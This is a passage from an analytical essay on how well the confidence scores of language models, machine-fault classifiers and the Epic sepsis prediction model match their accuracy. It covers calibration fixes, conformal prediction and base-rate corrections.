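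According to the same commentary, accuracy on the differential diagnosis was about 75% with partial credit. The two figures are compatible. Suppose a question has six options and a model judges each one correctly with a probability of 0.75, independently of the others. It gets all six right with a probability of 0.75⁶, or 0.18, so it fails 82% of the time. Requiring every option to be right lowers scores much more on long lists than on short ones, and a question about the final diagnosis probably has fewer correct options. Part of the contrast between early and late diagnosis may therefore come from the scoring.

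Part of the weakness in differential diagnosis is probably real, because accuracy was also lowest there when partial credit counted. Leaving a disease off the list can be serious too, since doctors don't usually test for a disease they haven't thought of. But the researchers didn't give the cases to doctors, so nobody knows how often doctors would fail under the same rule. They also switched off web search and any optional reasoning setting, though models designed for reasoning still did better than the others.

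Rao and colleagues conclude that language models settle too early on a single answer, while doctors preserve uncertainty. This conclusion is about confidence, which the study didn't measure. A model may give an incomplete list of possible conditions because it assigns too much probability to its first answer, or because it leaves room for other answers but fails to produce the right one. To distinguish these cases, researchers would have to ask the model for a probability for each condition on its list, and for "something else".

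### Confidence as information arrives

A good confidence score should be low when a patient has mentioned only one symptom and rise as evidence accumulates. *Towards Reliable Medical LLMs* (Ren, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) uses an invented consultation to show how a score can fail. A patient reports stomach pain, nausea and a slight fever, and the system diagnoses appendicitis with a confidence of 98 out of 100. When the patient mentions watery diarrhoea, the system abandons that diagnosis for a urinary infection, but its confidence falls only to 95.

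The researchers built a test of this problem using 583 cases, some of them real conversations between doctors and patients. They revealed each case in steps, starting with 1% of the information, then 20%, 40% and so on up to 100%. At each step a model named a diagnosis without seeing a list of options, and the researchers compared 27 ways of measuring its confidence.

No existing method was reliable on all three collections of cases. Some forms of stated confidence did comparatively well on the two collections of conversations but markedly worse on cases adapted from a licensing exam. Ren and colleagues explain that, in medicine particularly, the same symptoms can fit several diseases, so a diagnosis may agree with everything the patient has said before the patient has said enough to justify it. Repeated answers can then all agree even though the evidence is insufficient.

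The paper's own method, MedConf, checks whether there is enough information to support a diagnosis. The system proposes a diagnosis, looks up the disease's symptoms in medical references, and marks each one as present, contradicted or not yet mentioned. It combines the marks into a score, giving more weight to important symptoms. In the appendicitis example, many of the expected symptoms would be missing, so the score would start low. In tests with one model on one of the collections, MedConf's AUROC was 0.129 higher than the average of the 27 other methods.

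The method's designers made that comparison, and it mainly shows better discrimination. Ren and colleagues also measured whether confidence rose with accuracy, but a score can rise perfectly with accuracy and still be 30 points too high at every level. A doctor would have to recalibrate the score before comparing it with a decision threshold.

### Emergencies

Triage means deciding how urgently a patient needs care, often with very little information. A study in *Nature Medicine* ran a structured test of how ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's chatbot for health questions, makes these decisions. In *Please don't trust your chatbot for medical advice*, Marcus quotes the study's main result, that the chatbot under-triaged 52% of emergencies, recommending less urgent care than the patient needed. It was also inconsistent in showing warnings to patients in crisis.

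A patient who stays at home with an emergency can die, so an under-triage rate of 52% is alarming. But the rate measures decisions, which depend on a threshold as well as a probability. Suppose a system correctly gives a group of patients a 0.20 probability of an emergency but sends people to hospital only above 0.50. Its probabilities are calibrated, but it sends the whole group home because the threshold is far too high for emergencies. A system could also under-triage these patients by giving them a probability of 0.01, which would be a calibration failure. A lower threshold would fix the first problem, but the second requires better probabilities, and a count of missed emergencies doesn't show which problem a system has.

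The count of under-triaged patients is also incomplete without the number of people sent to hospital unnecessarily, because a system that told everyone to call an ambulance would never under-triage anyone.

Marcus treats this result, the study by Rao and colleagues and two others as converging evidence that people can't trust chatbots with medical questions. All four found serious failures, but only one, an audit of five chatbots in a BMJ journal, directly supports his complaint that the models are never in doubt. It found that nearly half of the answers were problematic and that the chatbots consistently expressed their answers with confidence. Because the auditors were judging text, this finding concerns the tone of the answers. A chatbot that sounds confident might still give a low confidence score if someone asked for one.

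### Comparisons with physicians

Other studies have found that models match or outperform doctors, including at the early stage where Rao and colleagues found them weakest. Brodeur and colleagues published one in *Science* in April 2026. According to a summary by the clinical reference service epocrates, physicians rated differential diagnoses for 76 emergency department cases without knowing whether a model or a doctor had written them. At initial triage, the model identified the correct diagnosis or something very close to it in 67.1% of cases, compared with 50.0% to 55.3% for the attending physicians.

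The study tested OpenAI's o1-preview, a model from 2024, so the result doesn't come from the latest systems. According to the commentary on Peter Attia MD, the model matched or exceeded physicians in all six of the study's experiments. Its advantage at triage was 9 to 13 patients out of 76, so the exact size is uncertain. The model also worked only from text, while an emergency doctor can see how ill a patient looks.

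Brodeur and Rao seem to reach opposite conclusions about early diagnosis because they set different tasks. Brodeur's reviewers checked whether the model's answer included the patient's actual disease or something close to it, while Rao required the complete set of correct options. A model can name the right disease in two cases out of three and still produce a fully correct list in fewer than one case out of five. Having the right disease on the list matters more for a patient, and Brodeur's study has the further advantage of comparing the model with humans.

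Results also vary by question type within a single exam. *Discrepancy between medical knowledge and clinical reasoning* describes a prenatal diagnosis test on which language models equalled or outscored a mid-career physician overall. ChatGPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 got every matching question right. On questions that described a patient and required combining history, stage of pregnancy and test results, even the best model scored up to 25 percentage points below the chief physician. The models recalled facts at least as well as the doctors, but their recall poorly predicted how well they handled a case.

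These comparisons measure accuracy, but they can't show whether a model's confidence was lower for the diagnoses it got wrong. A hospital that wanted a doctor to review the doubtful cases would need to know this, because a model that beats a doctor by 12 points at triage still misses a third of the diagnoses.

Katz and colleagues found that GPT-4 outscored physicians on exam questions in psychiatry and did about as well as physicians in internal medicine and general surgery. Omar and colleagues then tested GPT-4's confidence on 655 questions from that study and on reworded versions of them. GPT-4 was right 66% of the time but overconfident by 18 percentage points. Its mean confidence was 84.5% when it was right and 83.3% when it was wrong, so its scores were almost no help in identifying the third of its answers that were wrong.

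## Tests of confidence in engineering

Engineers question language models much as doctors do, and tests of the answers resemble the medical exams. Engineers also use smaller networks to identify a machine's fault from sensor data. Researchers can change the lighting, the faults or the whole machine and see how these networks' confidence scores change. Sometimes they can also check the answer against a number derived from physics.

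### Questions about dams and rivers

Hu, Shan and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Hydro-Science and Engineering Knowledge of Large Language Models*, compiled 4,000 multiple-choice questions in Chinese about water engineering, from rainfall and river flow to turbines, foundations and safety rules. Ten large commercial models got 74% to 80% right, and six smaller open models got 41% to 68%.

The commercial models averaged 83% on power systems but only 70% on industry standards. They were far better than the small models at reasoning and calculation (78% against 50%), but led by only nine points on standards. Hu and colleagues point out that standards change often and that training text covers them poorly. This can distort confidence as well as accuracy, because a model may assign high confidence to an outdated rule that many documents repeat.

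The researchers tested confidence in only two of the models. They showed each model a question and the answer it had given, and asked for a rating from 1 to 5. GLM-4-32B, the best of the small models, gave 81.4% of its answers a 5, and 74.4% of those were right. Only 34.8% of the answers it rated 4 were right, so a 4 from this model meant that the answer was probably wrong, though most people would take it to mean "fairly sure".

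The model answered 68% of the 4,000 questions correctly, so it made about 1,280 errors. It gave about 830 of those wrong answers the top rating. An engineer who double-checked every answer rated 4 or lower would have found only about a third of the errors.

A rating from 1 to 5 isn't a probability, so the size of the overconfidence depends on how we convert it to one. If 5 means certainty, the model was overconfident by 26 percentage points on those answers. If 5 covers 80% to 100%, with an average of 90%, the gap is about 16 points.

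The other model, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, is much larger and did better. Its accuracy rose steadily from rating 3 to rating 5, with only slight overconfidence, and it was underconfident at the lowest ratings. But it gave 71.2% of its answers a 5. Its average rating was 4.64 when it was right and 4.15 when it was wrong, so an engineer could learn little from a single rating.

Six of the ten commercial models did worst on applied questions, such as how to manage sediment in a silted-up reservoir or why a turbine failed. Real projects are even harder because nobody supplies a list of options. When a model writes software, engineers can run the program on test cases instead of relying on the model's confidence, but they can't wait for a flood to test a flood-control plan.

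### How a classifier reads a vibrating machine

A rolling bearing supports a turning shaft on balls or rollers that run between an inner ring and an outer ring. If the outer ring has a pit, each ball that rolls over it makes a small knock. A sensor on the housing records the vibration tens of thousands of times a second, and a classifier must determine from this record whether the bearing is damaged and where.

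Wu (2025), in *A Trustworthy Industrial Fault Diagnosis Architecture*, describes the features engineers traditionally calculate from a vibration signal. The root mean square measures the signal's overall strength. Kurtosis is high when the signal contains occasional sharp spikes, such as those from knocking. A Fourier transform splits the signal into its frequencies, and strong vibration at twice the shaft's speed suggests that two shafts are out of line. Envelope analysis traces the outline of the rapid ringing after each knock, which shows how often the knocks occur. Many neural networks skip these steps and learn their own features from the raw signal.

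The network's last step is usually softmax, which divides all the probability among the labels it was trained on and can't leave any for an unknown fault. Suppose the labels are healthy, inner-ring damage, outer-ring damage and ball damage, and the bearing's lubrication has failed, a fault absent from the training data. The vibration looks a little like inner-ring damage, and the network produces raw scores of 6 for inner ring, 2 for outer ring, 1 for ball and 0 for healthy. Softmax turns these into a probability of 0.97 for inner-ring damage.

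The four probabilities must add up to 1, so the largest is at least 0.25 whatever the signal, and it can be far higher even when the fault is new. The 0.97 means that inner-ring damage fits the signal much better than the other three labels do, but it may still fit poorly.

### A different test rig

Classifiers that are highly accurate on data from one machine can perform poorly on data from another. In *A Multi-level Information Integration Framework for Physically Verifiable Fault Diagnosis*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) report 99.8% accuracy for a network trained and tested on bearing data from Case Western Reserve University. In *Calibrated Prediction Set in Fault Detection with Risk Guarantees via Significance Tests*, Mei, Li and colleagues (2025) trained five networks on data from the same university and tested them on data from Southeast University in China, then did the reverse.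 The networks were between 24% and 36% accurate, compared with about 25% for random guessing among the four labels.

The two studies used different networks and labels, but a gap this large must come mostly from the change of test rig. The 99.8% also looks inflated. Chen and colleagues cut each recording into short segments that overlap by half, and seem to have divided these segments, rather than whole recordings or bearings, between training and testing. If so, the training data included parts of many test segments.

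Mei and colleagues don't report how confident their networks were. But with four labels, confidence can't fall below 0.25, so a network that is right 30% of the time is almost certainly overconfident.

### Valves in a space launcher

Basora, Bocquet-Nouaille and colleagues (2025) report more encouraging results in *Fault detection and diagnosis for the engine electrical system*. They built a fault detector for the electrically driven valves that control fuel flow in a space launcher's engine. All their data came from a computer simulation of a valve, where they created faults by moving quantities such as friction or inertia outside their normal range. They simulated ten types of fault but used only three in the tests, because most of the ten overlapped too heavily with healthy running or with one another.

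The detector estimates the probability of a fault from a tenth of a second of readings. To limit false alarms, it raises an alarm only after the probability has stayed high for a while. It missed about 30% of the faulty runs, but its confidence was much lower on the faults it missed than on those it caught. For the fault type it missed most often, its confidence in the "healthy" verdict was only about 0.5.

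Average confidence was below 0.6 for correct "healthy" verdicts as well as wrong ones. In the first test, the detector correctly cleared about 58 of 60 healthy runs and wrongly cleared about 56 of 180 faulty ones, so a "healthy" verdict was right about half the time and a confidence near 0.5 was appropriate. The scores accurately reflected how unreliable "healthy" verdicts were overall, but were much less useful for identifying the wrong ones, so an engineer would have had to check nearly all of them.

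False alarms had the opposite problem, with an average confidence of about 0.85, partly because the detector raised an alarm only when the probability of a fault was above 0.75. Raising that threshold to 0.92 cut false alarms in the two tests from 21 to 1 but increased the share of missed faults from about 30% to 40%. Basora and colleagues treated false alarms as the more serious error, but whether they are depends on what the launcher does when the alarm sounds. The scores were also calibrated only if faults remained as common as in the calibration data.

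A separate part of the system checks for unknown faults using an autoencoder, a network that compresses a signal into a few numbers and tries to rebuild the original. The researchers trained it only on healthy running, so a large error in the rebuilt signal suggests something unfamiliar. The autoencoder detected every unknown fault in the test, but the researchers had made these faults by shifting signals far from their usual values, and they warn that real ones may be harder to detect. A new fault could easily look as much like healthy running as the simulated faults they had to leave out.

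### Temperature scaling

The simplest repair for overconfidence is temperature scaling, which divides all of a network's raw scores by one number, the temperature T, before softmax:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

In the bearing example, the raw scores of 6, 2, 1 and 0 gave a probability of 0.97 for inner-ring damage. A temperature of 2 lowers it to 0.79, and a temperature of 3 to 0.63. Developers choose T by trying different values on labelled cases that the network didn't train on and keeping the value that gives the lowest average penalty, calculated as in training. For a yes-or-no prediction, using this method is the same as Platt scaling of the raw score with d fixed at zero.

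This calibration method doesn't change the diagnosis, so accuracy stays the same. It fits only one number, so a small set of labelled cases is enough. Wu reports that it reduced the expected calibration error (ECE) by more than 75% on simulated machine faults.

A single temperature works well only if new cases need about the same correction as the cases used to fit it. Mao, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Anomaly-Informed Confidence Calibration for Vision-Based Safety Prediction*, using a small model car that steered itself by camera around a 20-metre indoor track. A network used a single image to predict the probability that the car would still be close enough to the middle of the track up to 50 frames later. An overhead camera recorded whether it was.

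The researchers trained the network on normal laps and then tested it in four new conditions. They darkened the track, blurred the image, disturbed the steering and throttle commands, or delayed and froze the camera feed. Their own method raises the temperature when the situation looks unfamiliar:

T = T₀ × exp(w₁u + w₂v)

T₀ is the ordinary temperature. The score u runs from 0 to 1 and measures how badly an autoencoder rebuilds the camera image, and v is a similar score for unusual movement and steering. The weights w₁ and w₂ set how much each score counts. If the network gives a 95% chance of staying on track, a temperature of 2 lowers it to 81% and a temperature of 4 to 68%. The method also averages the network's predictions over the original image and eight slightly altered copies. The researchers fitted the weights using artificial fog, frost, pixelation and other disturbances, but none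 of the four test conditions.

The table gives the ECE in each condition. The last column gives the ECE a program would have if it always output 0.5, whatever the camera showed, calculated from the share of frames in which the car was safe.

| Condition | No correction | Temperature scaling | Mao's method | Always 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darkness | 0.365 | 0.305 | 0.165 | 0.134 |
| Blur | 0.221 | 0.166 | 0.098 | 0.207 |
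| Disturbed controls | 0.251 | 0.194 | 0.076 | 0.024 |
| Delayed images | 0.259 | 0.206 | 0.127 | 0.074 |
| Average | 0.274 | 0.218 | 0.116 | 0.110 |

Temperature scaling reduced the ECE in darkness by only about a sixth. Mao and colleagues' method did much better, with an average ECE 37% below that of the best existing method they tried. The program that always outputs 0.5 had a slightly lower ECE still, so part of the improvement may come from moving every prediction towards 0.5. This lowers the ECE here because the car was safe in roughly half of the frames.

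The network's predictions were still more useful than a constant 0.5, because they gave some information about which frames were dangerous. Before any correction, the AUROC was 0.944 on normal laps and 0.676 in darkness. For predictions 50 frames ahead in darkness, it was 0.547, close to chance. Changing the temperature cannot recover information that the network failed to extract from the image.

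The experiment also shows that an ordinary confidence score is a poor guide to whether a case is unfamiliar. When Mao and colleagues used the network's own confidence to tell the new conditions from normal laps, the average AUROC was 0.542. Using the autoencoder's error gave 0.830. This error even detected most of the control faults, because a car that steers badly soon points its camera at unfamiliar views. For the same reason, adding the movement score v didn't improve the calibration.

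### Conformal prediction

Another fix is conformal prediction, which returns a set of possible answers that contains the right one with at least a chosen probability, such as 90%. It works with any classifier and doesn't assume that the data follow a particular distribution. Mei and colleagues apply it to bearings.

They take N calibration cases whose true labels they know. For each case they compute a strangeness score s, which is 1 minus the probability that the network gave to the true label. For a new bearing, they compute the same score for every possible label y and compare it with the calibration scores:

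p(y) = (1 + number of calibration cases with s greater than s(y)) / (N + 1)

At a 10% risk level, the set includes every label for which p(y) is above 0.10. If there are 99 calibration cases and the tenth-highest strangeness score is 0.85, a label stays in the set when its score is below 0.85, which means the network gave it a probability above 0.15. If the network gives 0.55 to inner-ring damage, 0.30 to ball damage, 0.10 to outer-ring damage and 0.05 to healthy, the set contains inner-ring damage and ball damage.

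The guarantee holds if the new bearing comes from the same source as the 99 calibration cases. The strangeness score of its true label is then equally likely to have any rank among the 100 scores, so there is a 10% chance that it is among the ten highest and the label drops out of the set. Statisticians call this condition exchangeability, which means that shuffling the new case in among the old ones would not change the probabilities.

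Mei and colleagues report that the sets contained the true label at least as often as promised, even on the other university's data. But the calibration cases also came from that university, because the researchers had set aside half of the test data for calibration. The result therefore shows only that the guarantee holds once someone has collected labelled examples from the new machine, and those examples could also help to retrain the network.

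The sets were also nearly useless, containing an average of between 3.0 and 3.8 of the four labels at a 10% risk level. A program that ignored the signal and included each label with a 90% chance would also include the correct label 90% of the time, with an average of 3.6 labels per set. In three of the ten combinations of network and data, the average set was larger than that. The large sets do at least show that the network can barely tell the four labels apart for these bearings, which a single diagnosis would have hidden.

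The guarantee also applies only to the average over all cases. If 75% of bearings are healthy, a method could cover 98% of the healthy ones and only 66% of the damaged ones and still reach 90% overall. The guarantee doesn't cover a bearing with a new kind of fault, because no set of known labels can contain the right answer. Basora and colleagues used a conformal method to set the alarm for unknown faults. They say the condition doesn't hold for their sensor readings, because successive windows overlap and so aren't independent.

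Users can also make mistakes when they turn a set into a decision. The method of Mei and colleagues calls a bearing faulty whenever its set contains any fault label, even if the set also contains "healthy". They claim that at a 10% risk level, at most 10% of healthy bearings will trigger false alarms. However, their proof counts only the cases in which the set omits "healthy". A healthy bearing whose set is "healthy or ball damage" also triggers a false alarm, and sets were usually large on the other university's data.

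### Checking a diagnosis against physics

Temperature scaling and conformal prediction both start from the network's own scores. Chen and colleagues instead compare each bearing diagnosis with a number that comes from mechanics. When the outer ring is damaged, the knocks come at a frequency that depends only on the bearing's shape and the shaft's speed:

f = (n / 2) × fᵣ × (1 − (d / D) × cos α)

Here n is the number of balls, fᵣ is the number of shaft turns per second, d is the ball diameter, D is the diameter of the circle on which the balls travel, and α is the angle at which they press against the rings. In the researchers' main test, the bearings had eight balls, a d/D of 0.237 and an angle of zero, and the shaft turned 25 times per second, so the frequency is 100 × 0.763, or 76.3 knocks per second. For damage to the inner ring, the minus sign becomes a plus and the frequency is 123.7.

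The network has an extra output that predicts the knocking frequency from the same short piece of signal. The system compares this prediction with the frequency that the formula gives for the fault the network has identified. If the network labels the fault "outer ring" but predicts 110 knocks per second, the mismatch shows that something is wrong, even when the true fault is unknown.

In the main test, the network diagnosed a fault 18,032 times and was wrong 230 times:

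| Difference from the formula | Diagnoses | Wrong | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 5 per second | 14,315 | 5 | 0.03% |
| 5 to 10 | 1,720 | 9 | 0.52% |
| 10 to 20 | 658 | 11 | 1.67% |
| Over 20 | 1,339 | 205 | 15.31% |

The check detected errors slightly less well overall than the ordinary confidence score, with an AUROC of 0.970 against 0.983. On a second dataset, with three different shaft speeds, it was clearly worse, at 0.871 against 0.969. It is mainly useful for catching errors that the confidence score misses. In the main test, 14 diagnoses with confidence above 0.99 were wrong, and 7 of those differed from the formula by more than 10 knocks per second.

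An engineer would have to review 905 confident diagnoses, 898 of them correct, to find those 7 errors. By the usual decision threshold, the review is worthwhile only if acting on a wrong diagnosis is more than about 130 times as bad as making a needless check. That may be true for an aircraft engine but probably isn't for a factory fan. The estimate is rough because it is based on only 7 errors.

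The check also covers only diagnoses of a fault, so it can't catch missed damage, which is usually the most serious mistake. The network labelled 182 pieces of signal from damaged bearings as healthy. Extending the check to "healthy" verdicts probably wouldn't help, because for many of the missed faults the predicted frequency was close to the shaft's own speed, the value that the researchers had trained the network to give for healthy bearings. The diagnosis and the predicted frequency come from the same internal features, so misleading features can make both wrong in the same way.

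The predicted frequency isn't really a measurement either. Each piece of signal lasts 16 milliseconds, long enough for about one knock from a damaged outer ring, so the network can't be counting knocks. Chen and colleagues think it relies on the shape of the signal. On the data with three shaft speeds, the network's average error was 6.1 knocks per second, compared with 9.4 for the best fixed guess for each type of fault, so it was using some information about speed as well as the type of fault. Conventional analysis of a four-second recording would be a more independent check, because it wouldn't use the network. It would cover about 300 knocks and could measure the frequency to within a fraction of a knock per second. All the damage in these tests was also artificial, and worn bearings in service may behave differently.

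The check supplies some of what understanding would. Engineers can use the formula to answer Woodward's "what if" questions. It predicts that the knocks will come twice as often if the shaft turns twice as fast, and it gives the new frequency if a mechanic fits a bearing with more balls of the same size on the same circle. A classifier that has learned only what damaged bearings sound like at one speed can't make these predictions. With the formula attached, the system can reject a diagnosis that conflicts with how the machine works, even if the network gives it 99% confidence.

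But the knowledge of mechanics is in the formula, which the engineers supplied. If S in "S understands T" is the network alone, the experiment gives little reason to say that it understands bearings. If S includes the formula and the comparison, the case is better, but only for the faults that the formula describes. Failed lubrication produces no such regular knock. A network trained to predict a frequency for every signal would still predict one, and if that happened to be near 123.7, a diagnosis of inner-ring damage would pass the check.

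## Evidence from systems in use

Researchers had caused the damage in those bearings on purpose, so they knew which bearings were faulty and why. In hospitals and on roads, systems face cases that nobody designed, and two kinds of record show how systems perform on them. In an external validation, researchers test a finished system on data from a place or time not used to build it. In an accident investigation, officials use logs, video and interviews to reconstruct how one failure happened.

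Hospital records and crash reports can uncover problems that the designers of a laboratory test didn't think to include, such as how many alerts a nurse gets in a shift. But neither has a control group. A hospital that installs a warning system may change other things at the same time, and a crash report leaves out the trips that ended safely. Both sources also often lack the system's confidence scores, without which it's impossible to tell whether its confidence was misplaced.

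### The Epic Sepsis Model

In 2021, 56% of US hospitals and health systems used electronic records software from Epic Systems, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. The software includes the Epic Sepsis Model, which repeatedly scores each patient's risk of sepsis from 0 to 100. Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic’s Sepsis Prediction Model* reports that Epic built the first version from more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015.

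In 2021 Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan published an external validation of the Epic Sepsis Model. According to HealthDay's *Clinical Benefit of Epic Sepsis Model in Question* (2021), the study covered 27,697 patients and 38,455 hospital stays between December 2018 and October 2019. The model's AUROC was 0.63, well below the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported. Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* reports that sepsis occurred in 7% of stays. When set to alert at a score of 6 or more, which was within Epic's recommended range, the model flagged 18% of patients but missed two-thirds of those with sepsis. The team also found that the model's scores were poorly calibrated.

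In every 1,000 stays, about 70 patients had sepsis. The model raised an alert for about 180 patients, but only about 22 of them had sepsis, and it missed about 48 patients who did. A patient with an alert had a 12% chance of having sepsis, compared with 7% for all patients.

Epic replied that the researchers had chosen a low threshold, which suits a rapid response team that wants to check many patients, and that a higher one would suit ordinary doctors and nurses. The threshold should depend on who responds to the alerts, but the model missed two-thirds of the cases at the low threshold and would have missed more at a higher one. The AUROC is calculated across all possible thresholds, so choosing a different one could not have improved it.

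Epic and its critics also disagreed about the 183 patients with sepsis whom the model flagged and clinicians might otherwise have missed. Epic presented them as a benefit, while the critics pointed out that they were only 7% of the sepsis cases. To find them, staff would have had to respond to alerts in about 6,900 stays, or 38 stays for each of these patients. By the usual decision threshold, responding is worthwhile if missing a case is more than about 37 times as bad as a needless check, which may well be true of a disease that can kill within days. But this calculation assumes that staff take every alert equally seriously, even after many false ones.

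Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, told the University of Michigan that most of the gap between 0.63 and Epic's figures came from the definition of sepsis. Epic had identified cases from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently, and had set the start of sepsis at the point when a clinician intervened. The Michigan team used a definition closer to the one US health authorities use and left out scores that came after a clinician had acted. Singh didn't think Epic's analysis was wrong, but he said it measured how well the model predicted sepsis "recognized by clinicians at the time it was recognized by clinicians".

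### Scores that followed the doctors

A second Michigan study tested how much the model depended on what doctors had already done. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection may be cribbing doctors’ suspicions* (2024) summarizes the results for 77,000 adults, nearly 5% of whom had sepsis. The model's AUROC was 0.87 when the study included scores from the whole hospital stay, and 0.62 when it included only scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. The AUROC was 0.53, barely better than chance, when the study included only scores from before anyone had ordered a blood culture, a standard test when doctors suspect a serious infection.

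The researchers suspected that some of the model's inputs, such as tests and antibiotics, reflected the doctors' own suspicion of sepsis. The late scores may have been accurate, since a patient whose doctor has just ordered a blood culture is more likely to have sepsis, but they were useless as a warning because the doctor already suspected it. The order for a blood culture works as a shortcut, much like the word "not" in BERT's test.

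Researchers can easily miss this when they test on stored records, because each file already covers the whole hospital stay and they don't have to ask what the doctors knew at each hour.

### The second version

Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022, using a different kind of model that each hospital can train further on its own records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, evaluated it on 227,091 patient encounters at four US health systems. The first version kept running in the background, so they could compare the two on the same patients. The AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92 for the new version and from 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. When they set the threshold to catch 60% of sepsis cases, 13% to 26% of the patients flagged by the new version had sepsis, about twice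 the rate for the old one.

The new version also did nearly as well before doctors had acted. Its AUROC was still between 0.80 and 0.90 when only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, a culture or a lactate test (another common test in suspected sepsis) were counted. This largely resolves the main criticism of the first version. In August 2025, however, more than 100 health care organizations were still using the first version, and 95 were using the second.

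The 60% figure excludes patients who developed sepsis in the first hour without an available blood count, because the new version isn't reliable that early without one. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan, so the model caught 60% of the remaining 70%, or 42% of the total.

The doctors in this study saw the alerts, which could have made the results look better than they were. The researchers counted a patient as having sepsis only if there were signs of organ failure and a doctor had ordered both a culture and antibiotics. An alert that prompted those orders would therefore help the patient meet the definition, and so help the alert count as correct. Wong and colleagues found no significant change in the rate of sepsis after the hospitals introduced the new version, which is somewhat reassuring. But those hospitals had already been using alerts from the old version,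 so the comparison can't show what would have happened without alerts.

Hospitals can avoid this problem by running a model silently, storing its scores without showing them to anyone. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) reports a silent test on 198,494 encounters at Mass General Brigham, a Boston-area hospital group. The AUROC was 0.89 with the same definition of sepsis. That is within the range from the four live systems, so seeing the alerts probably didn't distort the live results much. Even in a silent test, patients whose sepsis no doctor recognized or treated aren't counted as sepsis cases, so if the model flags one of them, the flag counts as a false alarm.

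### The calibration of the sepsis scores

Dutta and colleagues also report an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.05, using the definition of sepsis that the hospitals had trained the model on. That would be good on medical exam questions, where about 90% of answers are right. But only 2.9% of these patients had sepsis, so the average error was larger than the base rate. A program that gave every patient a score of 0.029 would have had an ECE of zero.

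Under another definition of sepsis, used for reporting hospital quality, 1.2% of patients had the condition and the ECE was 0.07. A score can't be below zero, so scores that were too low account for at most 0.012 of that error, and scores that were too high account for at least 0.058. If the researchers calculated the ECE in the usual way, the average score was at least 0.058, nearly five times the true rate. Some of the excess may come from using each patient's highest score, because the highest of dozens of scores tends to be too high.

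More than twice as many patients meet one definition of sepsis as meet the other, so no set of scores could have been calibrated for both. A score can be read as a probability of sepsis only under a stated definition.

The hospitals weren't using the scores as probabilities. Dutta and colleagues state that a score of 60 doesn't mean a 60% risk, and they found no threshold at which more than half of the flagged patients had sepsis. A hospital can still use such scores to rank patients, but it would have to recalibrate them before comparing them with a decision threshold.

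Measured discrimination also depends on whether researchers evaluate one score per patient or predictions throughout the stay. Most validations use one score per patient, usually the highest before sepsis began or before the patient went home, but ward staff see every alert as it comes. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) compared the two approaches in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, using 31,951 stays at three hospitals near Boston where the second version was running silently. With one score per patient, the AUROC was 0.86, with about six false alerts for every true one. When they instead checked at each hour whether sepsis followed within the next eight hours, the average AUROC was 0.62, with 24 false alerts for every true one.

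Tuttle and colleagues argue that the usual method overstates the model's performance because it uses knowledge of the future. For patients who developed sepsis, their version of this method took the highest score in the eight hours before onset and discarded earlier false alarms. Patients without sepsis also had much shorter stays, typically 4.7 hours versus 6.8 days, so the model had less time to raise a false alarm.

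The figure of 0.62 is lower than the results from other hospitals. When Wong and colleagues evaluated every score separately, the AUROC for sepsis within 12 hours was between 0.75 and 0.85. They used versions of the model trained further at each hospital, while the Boston study used the standard one. They also pooled scores from all stages of the stay. Both the scores and the risk of sepsis tend to be highest soon after arrival, so the pooled AUROC probably reflects in part how well the model distinguishes newly arrived patients from those admitted earlier, which an hour-by-hour comparison doesn't measure.

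None of these studies shows whether the alerts save lives. Dutta and colleagues found only one that suggests they might. In that study, the odds of death from sepsis in hospital were 44% lower after a hospital introduced alerts from the Epic model. The study compared patients before and after the change and identified sepsis from billing codes. If staff watching for sepsis also recorded more mild cases, the death rate would have fallen even if the alerts had helped nobody.

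### When the base rate changes

A score that is calibrated in one hospital can be badly wrong in another simply because the disease is less common there. Suppose a developer calibrates a system on 1,000 patients, half of whom are ill. The system gives a score of 0.90 to 90 of the 500 ill patients and 10 of the 500 healthy ones. The score is right because 90% of these 100 patients are ill.

A second hospital uses the same system on 1,000 patients, of whom only 5% are ill. If ill and healthy patients there get a score of 0.90 at the same rates as before, 18% and 2%, then 9 of the 50 ill patients and 19 of the 950 healthy ones get that score. Only 9 of these 28 patients are ill, so their score should be 0.32. A surgical team with a decision threshold of 0.60 would operate on all 28 if it trusted the score of 0.90, but on none of them if it knew the score should be 0.32.

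The general rule uses odds, the probability of being ill divided by the probability of not being ill. If b is the old base rate, b′ the new one and p the old score, the corrected score p′ satisfies

p′ / (1 − p′) = [p / (1 − p)] × [b′ / (1 − b′)] / [b / (1 − b)]

In the example, the old odds are 9, and the change in base rate divides them by 19. Odds of 9/19 correspond to a probability of 9/28, or 0.32.

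Shifts of this size happen because researchers often choose their samples to include many ill people. *Diagnostic potential of extended inflammation parameters for sepsis identification* studied 157 people, of whom 53 (33.8%) had sepsis. The paper estimates a realistic rate of 5% to 15% among emergency department patients with suspected infections, and states that its model's probabilities aren't meaningful there without complete recalibration. By the formula, even a score of 0.50 that was perfectly calibrated in this sample would correspond to a probability between 0.09 and 0.26 in those departments.

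The four health systems studied by Wong and colleagues show base rates at work in live alerts. The threshold at each was the one that caught 60% of the sepsis cases in the analysis:

| Health system | Patients with sepsis | AUROC | Patients without sepsis who triggered an alert | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 4.1% | 0.82 | 17% | 13% |
| Oregon | 6.4% | 0.85 | 12% | 26% |
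| Emory | 3.5% | 0.90 | 6% | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 0.92 | 4% | 20% |

The model was best at distinguishing patients with sepsis from other patients at MetroHealth in Cleveland, but its alerts were right less often there than in Oregon, because sepsis was less than a third as common. If sepsis had been as common at MetroHealth as in Oregon, about half of MetroHealth's alerts would have been right.

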